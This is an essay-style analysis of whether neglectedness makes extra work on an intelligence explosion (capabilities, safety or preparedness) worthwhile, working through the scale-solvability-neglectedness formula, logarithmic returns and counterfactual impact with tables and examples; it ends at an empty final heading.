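# Neglectedness and marginal impact in deciding whether to work on the intelligence explosion

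## The claim that a few people could matter a great deal

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises quickly far beyond the human level. For about two decades, some people who expect this have argued that one more person working on it can make an unusually large difference, because a great deal depends on how it goes and few people are trying to affect it.

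Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute), made this argument in a five-minute talk written for a small conference in 2007. He pointed out that human intelligence produced nearly everything in the room. A technology that improves on intelligence would help its makers build a better version of it, and what happens to the world then depends on what kind of mind goes through that tipping point. He therefore called this "probably the single most important issue in the world". He said that almost no one was paying it serious attention and that "the marginal impact of additional efforts could be huge".

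Those last claims take up three sentences of the talk, and only the word "and" connects the third to the other two. The third may well follow from the others, but that needs further argument.

### What an intelligence explosion is

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke this into steps: first AI of at least human level, then AI more intelligent than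 any human, then AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, all on the condition that no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to build another, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers also assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which a critic may deny.

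A more recent version of the argument doesn't require a single machine that redesigns itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. AI already does part of the work of improving AI. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, spent eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models' benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate and credited most of the gain to AI, with people still in control, as The Indian Express'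 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a speed-up of only about 1.4 times from the public scores, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the fully automated version of AI improving AI).

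### The argument in full

Suppose an intelligence explosion is at least a real possibility. We need six further premises to turn that into career advice.

1. The stakes are very large.
2. Few people work on the problem.
3. Where few people work, one more person achieves more.
4. The work can change the result.
5. The change is for the better.
6. Nobody else would do the same work anyway.

**Conclusion:** a capable person has strong reason to take it up.

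Yudkowsky asserted that the stakes are large and the workers few, and his use of the word "marginal" implied the claim about small fields. His remark that everything depends on which kind of mind comes first implies that the work can change the result. He gave no argument that the change would be for the better, or that nobody else would bring it about.

Advocates defend the premise about stakes at greatest length. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the possible harms. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The bad outcome is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The premise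 doesn't require any of this to be likely. Stakes this large would still be large when multiplied by a 5 percent probability, and Chalmers holds that even a small chance of an explosion makes it worth asking how to influence the outcome.

But for a few people to matter a great deal, their work must be able to change the result, and high stakes and neglect don't show that it can. The Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and almost nobody is working on the problem, but someone who started today would presumably achieve nothing. Chalmers's defeaters give some support to the premise that work on superintelligence can change the result. Disinclination and active prevention are matters of human choice, so on his account the arrival of superintelligence depends partly on what people choose. That leaves open whether it depends on the choices of any one person now considering a career.

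Chalmers reported in 2010 that academics had largely ignored Good's article and that the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops. This is decent evidence that the topic was neglected then, but poor evidence about 2026, when large companies employ people to do some of the work. Even if the field is small, that helps the argument only if small fields offer newcomers better opportunities. They often do, because the first people to arrive take the easiest and most valuable tasks and leave harder ones for later arrivals, but sometimes a lone researcher gets nowhere for lack of colleagues, data or an agreed question.

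If the premise that the change is for the better is false, the conclusion reverses, rather than just weakening as it would if one of the other premises were false, and the large stakes become a reason against doing the work. If someone is 55 percent confident that her work will help and 45 percent confident that it will do an equal amount of harm, her expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if she were certain of helping. At even odds it would be zero, however much is at stake.

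This sort of doubt comes up even over safety work. METR's assessment is meant to tell outsiders how quickly the risks are growing. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that saying what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also cited commercial sensitivity, so one may discount his defence somewhat. Still, a finding that helps governments prepare could plausibly also help a rival company catch up.

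The last premise, that nobody else would do the same work anyway, is stronger than the argument needs. If someone else would do the work a year later, or half as well, a person who does it now still makes a difference, though a smaller one. The argument would fail if someone else would do the work just as well and just as soon.

A strong premise in this argument can't make up for a weak one. If the work changes nothing, or a replacement would have done all of it at the same time, the conclusion fails however high the stakes are. Even a strong reason to work on this problem doesn't settle the choice, because another problem may offer a stronger one. Philanthropists who compare problems usually multiply scale, solvability and neglectedness.

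### Three kinds of work

"Working on the intelligence explosion" can mean at least three jobs, and Good's writings contain the germ of a case for each.

He opens his 1966 article by claiming that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who believes that has a case for **capabilities research**, work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable, because building the machine sooner would itself do good. In 2026 AI companies do this work on a large scale and hand a growing share of it to their own systems. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though the company cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.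 The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, still credited every core idea they named to people. A newcomer to capabilities research therefore competes with machines for some of the routine tasks and would have to contribute mainly through ideas and judgement.

Good's best-known sentence says that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence tend to drop this condition, as Gizmodo points out, and Chalmers's quotation ends just before it. **Safety research** is the technical work of trying to meet the condition, by making AI systems do what people intend and avoiding catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their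 institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In the 2007 talk, Yudkowsky described his own part in this as studying whether an AI that modifies itself would keep its original goals. He wanted to know this so that "we can build an AI and have some idea of what will happen". He therefore saw safety research as a step towards building such an AI, though he later came to oppose building one.

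**Preparedness work** covers policy, governance and other non-technical work on how society meets an intelligence explosion. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many more worries, including that whoever controls superintelligent AI might use it to seize power, that new weapons might spread, and that somebody will have to decide what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. They propose, among other things, spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and starting early on the law for digital beings. To illustrate the problem of pace, they imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how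 to reply to Khrushchev.

One objection to preparedness work is that safe superintelligent AI, once it exists, could do it better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but they answer that others will arrive before such AI does and that some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only beforehand. I think this answer requires only a serious chance of rapid change and a task that people can't leave until later, not a precise forecast.

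These jobs overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse count building AI tools for collective decision-making as preparation, and that is partly engineering. The jobs also affect one another. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster AI research could outpace the work of measuring what systems can do, assessing the risks and testing protections. A capabilities researcher who speeds up AI research may therefore leave safety researchers and policymakers with less time.

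So the strength of the argument depends on which job it is meant to recommend. For capabilities research, the claims that few people do it and that nobody else would do it look doubtful because so many companies compete to do it, and the main dispute is whether it is better to have more capable systems sooner. It is easier to believe that safety research changes things for the better, but this isn't guaranteed, since a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it easier to sell. For preparedness work, it is often hard to tell whether a policy researcher can change the result at all, because governments and a handful of executives make the decisions.

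### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

The remaining ambiguity is in the phrase "make a difference". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field of 100 safety researchers finds 200 dangerous flaws in AI systems each year. One more researcher joins, and because her colleagues have already found the easier flaws, the total rises only to 200.5. If she had turned down her funded post at an institute, the institute would have hired the runner-up, who would have brought the total to 200.4. Assume for now that neither of them would do anything else of value.

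| Measure | Calculation | Flaws found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact | 200 ÷ 100 | 2 |
| Marginal impact | 200.5 − 200 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual impact | 200.5 − 200.4 | 0.1 |

Average impact is the field's total achievement divided by the number of people in it. Marginal impact is the good one more person does, given what is already there. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a particular person acts and what would have happened otherwise, including what others would have done in her place. Someone who judged the job by the field's record would expect 2 flaws a year from it, twenty times the difference she actually makes by accepting.

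The premise that one more person achieves more where few people work is about the marginal figure. The premise that nobody else would do the work lets an advocate treat that figure as the counterfactual one. If the institute would have left the post empty, both figures are 0.5.

The counterfactual figure is not always so small when there is a rival candidate. Suppose the runner-up loses the post, joins a second institute that would otherwise have hired nobody, and finds 0.3 flaws a year there. The total is then 200.8 flaws a year if the first researcher accepts and 200.4 if she declines, so her counterfactual impact is 0.4. A full account would also subtract whatever good she would have done in another career.

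The same calculation works for a capabilities researcher, with impact measured in how many days sooner powerful AI arrives instead of in flaws. If the runner-up for the job is also capable, taking it speeds up AI by less than the marginal figure suggests, which makes the job less worth taking if earlier arrival is good and less harmful if it is bad.

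## How neglectedness is weighed against scale

Nobody can look up the marginal impact of one more safety researcher. The example above used invented numbers to get half a flaw per year, and a real field seldom has a single product to count. People who compare problems therefore split marginal impact into factors that are easier to guess, and multiply the guesses. How much neglectedness can make up for small scale depends on how they define those factors.

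### The formula

With its units written out, the usual split is:

**good done / extra person** = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The formula multiplies scale, solvability and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, so it cancels. The increase in resources cancels in the same way between solvability and neglectedness, which leaves good done per extra person. These terms cancel whatever their values, so the formula can't be false, and people who disagree about its results are disagreeing about the inputs.

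Neglectedness is the only input that can be found by counting. If R people already work on a problem, one more raises the effort by 1/R, which is 0.1 percent when R is 1,000 and 10 percent when R is 10. The same goes for money, with R as the annual budget in dollars and one more dollar in place of one more person. Whether the added effort leads to progress depends on solvability. As R approaches zero, 1/R grows without limit, so a task that nobody has attempted would look infinitely attractive unless its solvability fell to match.

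Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. He compared broad "causes" by their importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, according to *ITN framework* (short for importance, tractability and neglectedness), an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors the units shown above in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, then published his version. Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, as 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* discloses, so the use of the method by both organisations is not much independent evidence that it works.

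### A worked comparison

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on a logarithmic scale because the inputs differ enormously. For example, people spend about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, so factory farming is over 1,000 times more neglected. Two extra points on the scale mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

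| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Neglectedness: annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | |
| 14 | 1% | | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | | 1 or fewer | $100,000 or less |
| 10 | 0.01% | | 10 | $1 million |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100% | 100 | $10 million |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 10% | 1,000 | $100 million |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 1% | 10,000 | $1 billion |
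| 2 | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 0.01% | 1 million | $100 billion |

Suppose that solving a problem completely would lower the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1 percent of it. The second thousand people would then lower the risk by 1 percent of 10 points, or 0.1 points. On average, each of them would lower it by 0.0001 points, or one in a million. Adding the scores gives the same answer. Scale 16, solvability 4 and neglectedness 6 add up to 26, halfway between the totals of 24 and 28 that 80,000 Hours converts into cuts of 0.00001 percent and 0.001 percent.

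About eight billion people are alive, so one in a million is worth some 8,000 lives in expectation, even if we leave out everyone born later. The estimate is an average over the second thousand people. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort yields the same further gain, the first of them would achieve about 1.4 times the average, but that correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the estimate.

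Now change the numbers, keeping solvability fixed.

| Problem | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Sum | Cut in extinction risk per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 1,000 staff | 16 | 4 | 6 | 26 | 1 in 1 million |
| Large, 10,000 staff | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 times smaller, 10 staff | 12 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 times smaller, 100 staff | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 1 in 10 million |

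If two problems are equally solvable and one has a hundredth of the other's scale, a newcomer does as much good on the smaller problem with ten staff as on the larger one with 1,000, because the smaller problem also has a hundredth of the workers. If the larger problem has 10,000 staff and the smaller still has ten, the newcomer does more good on the smaller one. But if the smaller problem has 100 staff and the larger has 1,000, the newcomer does ten times more good on the larger one. Neglect therefore offsets scale only if the smaller problem's workforce is smaller by at least the same factor as its scale.

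This comparison assumes that ten more people would solve as large a share of the small problem as 1,000 more would solve of the large one, which could easily be wrong. If ten more people would solve only 0.1 percent of the small problem, its total drops to 24 and the two problems no longer tie.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when total scores differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100, and it treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. The tenfold gaps in the table fall below the 4-point threshold, so growth from 1,000 to 10,000 staff wouldn't settle whether a newcomer should work on something else. Her personal fit could matter more, since 80,000 Hours gives up to 4 further points for it.

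80,000 Hours calls its conversions into lives and risk "extremely approximate" and recommends using the scores only to compare problems. It also says its measures of scale are not fully up to date with its thinking. One row of its full scale table equates a 0.1 percent cut in extinction risk with saving 100 million years of healthy life each year, and gives a cure for cancer as the example. These equivalences depend on judgements it doesn't fully explain, including how much future generations count. A reader who gives future people less weight could score extinction risk several points lower on scale, which would matter as much as a large change in the head count.

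### What counts as the problem

Whether AI is neglected depends on how the problem is defined. To an advocate of capabilities research, the problem is that AI is not yet capable enough, so everyone AI companies employ to make it more capable counts towards R. The case for joining them then has to rest on scale and solvability.

If the work is harmful, each newcomer does more harm in a small field than in a large one. A logarithmic score can't represent this harm, since negative numbers have no logarithm. Someone who scores only the size of the effect could give a harmful activity a high total.

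People do mistake harmful projects for helpful ones. Scared Straight, an American programme, took young offenders to visit prisons, hoping to frighten them away from crime. They committed fewer crimes afterwards than before, so the programme seemed to work, but similar young people who had never taken part improved more. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the programme caused over $200 of social harm for every dollar spent, though it suspects this is too pessimistic.

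An estimate for "AI safety" can easily take its scale from one problem and its head count from another. Lizka Vaintrob discusses this mistake in *ITN 201* (2025), a post on errors in quick estimates of this kind. Suppose someone gives a scale score of 16 to avoiding every catastrophe that an intelligence explosion could cause, but counts only technical safety researchers and finds 1,000. Regulators, security staff and policy researchers also work to avoid those catastrophes. If including them raises the count to 10,000, the total score falls from 26 to 24.

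Alternatively, the estimator could keep the 1,000 researchers and reduce the scale to what safety research alone could achieve. Vaintrob thinks that no amount of technical alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the intended goals, could bring the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable down to roughly zero. If it could remove at most a tenth of the original risk, the scale becomes 14 and the total is again 24. She accepts either correction as long as all the factors describe the same problem.

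Some work helps solve a problem without being aimed at it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research done for other purposes. Similarly, in AI safety, engineers who make a model follow instructions so that customers will pay for it may also make it safer. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this indirect work out when it assesses neglectedness and adjusts for it when it assesses solvability.

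A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose 1,000 people do safety research directly, indirect work is worth another 9,000 people, and doubling all 10,000 would solve 1 percent of the problem. Doubling only the direct researchers would add a tenth to the total effort, so it would solve roughly 0.1 percent. Counting everyone gives a neglectedness score of 4 and a solvability score of 4, while counting only the direct researchers gives 6 and 2, so the sum is 8 either way. Counting only the direct researchers but keeping the 1 percent figure would wrongly give a sum of 10, making a newcomer look ten times as useful as she is.

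Money can also show that a field is less neglected than its head count suggests. The scoring table implies spending of $100,000 a year per worker. If safety researchers cost $1 million a year each, including computing power for their experiments, 1,000 of them cost $1 billion a year, and neglectedness is 4 instead of 6. 80,000 Hours says to use whichever measure gives the lower score, because that is where most of the resources are. (Its own example, $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, scores 4 in the text but 2 by its table.) 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This prevents an obscure problem from ranking first merely because the scorer hasn't heard of the people working on it.

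An accurate count of today's workers can still mislead. Vaintrob points out that earlier researchers may have tried an approach and given it up. She also warns that a global problem will probably receive much more effort later if it is gaining attention or if people will automate work on it as soon as they can. Safety research fits both descriptions fairly well. Someone who expects AI systems to be doing most safety research in a few years should include that work in R, unless they have reason to think that their own contribution must come first.

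The comparison also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours observes that well-chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. This doesn't show that global health is a poor field to enter, because someone who enters it can choose to work on malaria. The same issue could arise in comparing "AI safety" with a narrower piece of preparedness work, such as deciding what legal rights digital beings should have. If ten people work on those rights and 1,000 on safety, and the two problems are equally solvable, the narrow one needs only a hundredth of the scale to be equally pressing. It would be fairer to compare it with the most promising part of safety research.

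Broad definitions can produce the opposite error. According to a common rule of thumb, solvability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. The argument for the rule assumes logarithmic returns, which means that on a problem ten times less solvable than an ordinary one, it would take ten doublings of effort, about a thousandfold increase, to achieve what one doubling achieves on the ordinary problem. Few solvable problems seem to be that difficult.

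Vaintrob shows how somebody could exploit this by taking a plan to vaccinate 100 people and redefining the problem to include 100,000 more who are very hard to reach because they live in a war zone. Scale rises about 1,000-fold, which adds 6 points. Hardly anyone is trying to vaccinate the new group, so neglectedness stays about the same, and the rule of thumb lets solvability fall by at most 4 points. The plan gains 2 points, even though the next worker will vaccinate the same people as before.

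These warnings seem opposed but are consistent. A narrow problem looks better when somebody has chosen it for its promise, and a broad one does when somebody has added to its scale without checking whether anyone can make progress on the additions. In both cases, it helps to ask what the next person would do. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors, 2023) goes further and proposes measuring how neglected a particular solution is. If thousands of people work on AI safety but only five work on a promising method, the smaller number does seem relevant to a newcomer who would be the sixth. But the other researchers may already have solved some of what the method was supposed to solve, so the estimate of scale must include only what the method could still achieve.

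### Leverage instead of neglectedness

A count of workers is useful because people expect later workers to achieve less than earlier ones. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder examine what becomes of the formula when that expectation fails, in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022). Write W for the work on a problem and X for the progress made. The progress from a little more work is

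dX/dW = (dX / %dW) × (1/W)

where %dW is the proportional increase in work. The term in the first bracket is solvability and 1/W is neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic, so that X = *a* log W, solvability is simply the constant *a*. It stays the same as the field grows, and 1/W accounts for the whole decline in marginal impact.

If returns are linear, with X = W, each worker achieves as much as the last. A field of ten is still a hundred times more neglected than a field of 1,000, but a newcomer would achieve the same in either, so a high 1/W is no longer a reason to join. The formula gets this right only because solvability, as defined, is a hundred times higher in the larger field. MacAskill and colleagues find it somewhat counterintuitive that a problem should become more tractable just because more people work on it.

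Their alternative begins with the whole job. Let W₀ be the total work needed to solve the problem and X₀ the progress that counts as a full solution. Then

dX/dW = (X₀ / W₀) × leverage

The ratio X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job, and leverage is the progress the next unit would make divided by that average. For example, if a problem needs 10,000 years of work, the average year solves 0.01 percent of it. If the next year would solve 0.03 percent, leverage is 3. Leverage is always 1 when returns are linear and falls as the field grows when returns diminish, but a busy field may still have high leverage if easy tasks remain.

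This comes closer to what the argument for joining a small field needs, which is that the next person will do better than the average one. But leverage is much harder to measure. One can roughly count safety researchers, but working out their leverage requires knowing how much research it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody knows. MacAskill and colleagues call the older definitions "perfectly sensible" and useful in many contexts. People will probably keep using 1/R for safety research and preparedness work, with leverage as a reminder of what 1/R is meant to represent.

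### The neglected challenges of an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparedness work largely on the ground that few people do it, and they make this case qualitatively, without scores. They say the risk of an AI takeover attracts growing attention but is "still much more neglected than it should be", and that the wider range of challenges "looks alarmingly neglected".

"More neglected than it should be", unlike 1/R, compares the effort a problem receives with the effort it deserves, so a problem with 10,000 workers could qualify if it were important enough. Anyone who scores neglect in this sense and then multiplies by scale has counted scale twice. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes a similar mistake, in which neglect supplies most of the case for a cause. The cause scores well on neglectedness,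 then on importance because neglect has left the problem serious, and then on tractability because nobody has yet taken the best approaches. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this because they don't multiply anything, but a reader who turns their adjectives into scores might make the mistake.

Their argument is more persuasive where they discuss particular challenges. They say that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protection digital people should have, and that the subject will probably not receive serious attention before an intelligence explosion, so even drawing attention to it would be valuable. They suggest that neglect also helps in space governance, because advocates may have only a fairly small community of experts to convince. Hardly anyone in space law is concerned with missions beyond the Solar System, so a treaty clause requiring broad international consent for such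 missions might meet little resistance. Few people have a settled position to defend, which is a different advantage from having easy research questions left over.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't recommend working on every neglected topic, however. They would mostly leave some problems to later AI, including nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences, though they would still have some people develop expertise now. In the formula, R is small for these problems, but doubling the effort today would solve very little.

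Vaintrob uses "preparing for the intelligence explosion" as an example of a field whose estimates are easy to inflate. Someone might count an ideal allocation of all resources beyond the Earth as part of success, which adds an astronomical amount of scale even though nobody may have any idea how to achieve that allocation. She would narrow the field to understanding the issues better and advancing research on AI strategy, and lower the scale accordingly. She trusts these estimates for narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes, but trusts them less as problems become broader and more speculative. On that view, a score for preparedness work as a whole deserves very little weight.

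She also suggests asking whether one can picture success and say where twice the effort would go. The treaty clause does fairly well on this test, since its advocates would have to draft it and persuade the experts and governments involved. It also has a deadline. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, that major new agreements on the use of outer space were likely by around 2027. If they are right, a space lawyer who takes up the question now might still influence the text, but a student who needs several years of training would probably arrive too late, however neglected the subject is.

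## When a small field means a large marginal effect

A small head count is a good guide to marginal impact when returns are logarithmic, so the value of seeking out small fields depends largely on how common such returns are. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people should expect roughly logarithmic returns when they have very little idea how hard a problem is.

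### Why returns might be logarithmic

He had in mind problems that somebody needs to solve only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor, building a superintelligent machine or writing a concrete description of human values. Nobody knows how hard these are to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people could estimate the cost fairly well, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

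Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty D. Effort below D achieves nothing, and effort of D solves the problem completely. Suppose D is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between *a* and *b*, so that it is as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale this range has a width of ln(*b*/*a*), and a field that has put in effort R has covered ln(R/*a*) of it. So

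chance of success by effort R = ln(R/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

and the gain from one more unit of effort, which is the derivative, is

marginal gain = 1 / (R × ln(*b*/*a*))

If a safety problem might take anywhere from one researcher-year to a million to solve, and each order of magnitude is equally likely, then each doubling of effort within that range adds ln 2 / ln 1,000,000, or about 5 percentage points, to the chance of solving it. The gain is the same whether effort grows from 10 researcher-years to 20 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

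| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Gain from one more year, judged at the outset | Gain from one more year if the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1 in 138 | 1 in 115 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 13,800 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 83% | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 230,000 |

The last column takes into account that people still working on a problem have presumably not solved it. Their failure so far rules out every difficulty below R, and the narrower range that remains makes the next year of work look more promising than it did at the outset. With this adjustment, the gain falls about sixtyfold between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years, instead of a hundredfold.

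R here means all the effort so far, while the three-factor formula usually counts the people working now. The two stay in proportion if a field grows at a steady rate. But if 1,000 people work on safety and most of them arrived last year, they have had little time to do the easy tasks, so the head count overstates how many of those tasks are done.

The even spread only approximates what anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very hard cases, which also makes the next unit's chance of success proportional to 1/R. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the version of his argument on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems follows such a curve. The assumption does need that kind of evidence, and people should replace it when they know more. For example, if making an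 AI system safe requires 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing as well as a new idea, the first few hundred researcher-years can't succeed, however easy the idea is.

The same model shows how easily a group can overestimate its importance. Suppose the world will put 1,000 researcher-years into an all-or-nothing safety problem before it is too late, and the group can add 500. If its members treat their best guess of the difficulty, say 1,400 researcher-years, as certain, they will conclude that success depends entirely on them. If the difficulty is instead spread over six orders of magnitude, their 500 years raise the chance of success by ln(1.5)/13.8, or about 3 percentage points. If they knew the difficulty to within a single order of magnitude that included both 1,000 and 1,500, the increase would be 18 points. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), which makes this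 argument about AI alignment among other problems, recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that people should expect not to make the difference but that a small chance of doing so may still justify the work.

### From one problem to a whole field

Cotton-Barratt argues that the returns to a research field with many problems will also be roughly logarithmic if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and the harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten years each and ten that take 100. If people start with the easiest, the first ten problems take ten researcher-years in total, the next ten take another 100 and the last ten take another 1,000. Each batch is worth about the same but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

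Returns diminish even if people don't know which problems are easiest. If they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems, the easy ones still get solved first. Returns diminish a little more slowly in this case, because effort shifts from solved problems to the remaining ones. Cotton-Barratt modelled this with 100 problems of equal value, each 5 percent harder than the last. When total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspects that real fields show less of this effect, since answering questions usually raises new ones.

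He excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best, and safety research might be such a field. If a reliable way to give AI systems the intended goals would matter more than everything else the field could find, the field behaves like a single problem of unknown difficulty. Logarithmic returns then describe what people should expect beforehand, but the field could actually make little progress for decades and then a lot at once.

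Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict. American drug approvals show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt doubts that a shortage of easy discoveries fully explains it. Stricter regulation could presumably have a similar effect. His other industrial example is the experience curve, in which each doubling of production cuts the cost of a good by a fixed percentage. This fits logarithmic returns if manufacturers learn in proportion to what they produce and each improvement cuts costs by a fixed percentage.

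Someone has to decide which discoveries are first-rate before counting them, and many other processes could produce a straight line. Still, Cotton-Barratt says he derived the pattern before he knew of Rescher's work, so the agreement is somewhat more impressive than if he had fitted a curve to the data. He also says the pattern can break down at the beginning and end of a field, so it may not apply to a field as young as safety research.

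### How much solvability can vary

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Kwa (2022) uses logarithmic returns to defend the rule of thumb that solvability rarely varies more than a hundredfold. Kwa starts from a typical problem, where one doubling of effort would solve 10 percent. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more solvable, but important problems that easy are rare. For a problem to be ten times less solvable, our uncertainty about its difficulty in the model above would have to span 100 doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about a problem they seriously consider working on.

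For the same reason, a bad guess about difficulty may change the estimate little. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of achieving it by the time spending has reached 100 times its present level. The benefit per dollar is then about 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100), or $22. If spending had to reach 10,000 times its present level, the benefit would only halve, to $11, because it is inversely proportional to the logarithm of that multiple. But if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever succeeding, the benefit would drop to about 4 cents. The rule of thumb therefore applies to problems that people have a fair chance of eventually solving.

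Kwa lists several exceptions. Some problems have linear returns, such as clearing a heap of rubbish from a back yard, where each lorry-load costs about as much as the last. Others may have no solution, such as teleportation if the laws of physics forbid it. For some problems, nobody has a plan of attack. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

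A commenter on Kwa's post suggested that safety research may belong with Hamming's examples. The commenter said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Another commenter estimated that researchers had already spent at least 100,000 hours on technical alignment without agreeing on a solution, assuming 20 people working 20 hours a week for five years. In the logarithmic model this is weak evidence of difficulty, because 100,000 hours is about 50 full-time years, which leaves most of a range of six orders of magnitude unexplored.

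The commenters then argued about a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. One thought her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1 percent, since she might find a trick. Another replied that it could well be lower, because by then she would have tried everything she knew. They came to think that her chance depends on whether she can learn new material. Safety researchers, as a field, can do this by borrowing methods from other subjects and running experiments on models that didn't exist a few years ago, so they are less likely than the student to be completely stuck.

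### Fields that follow a different curve

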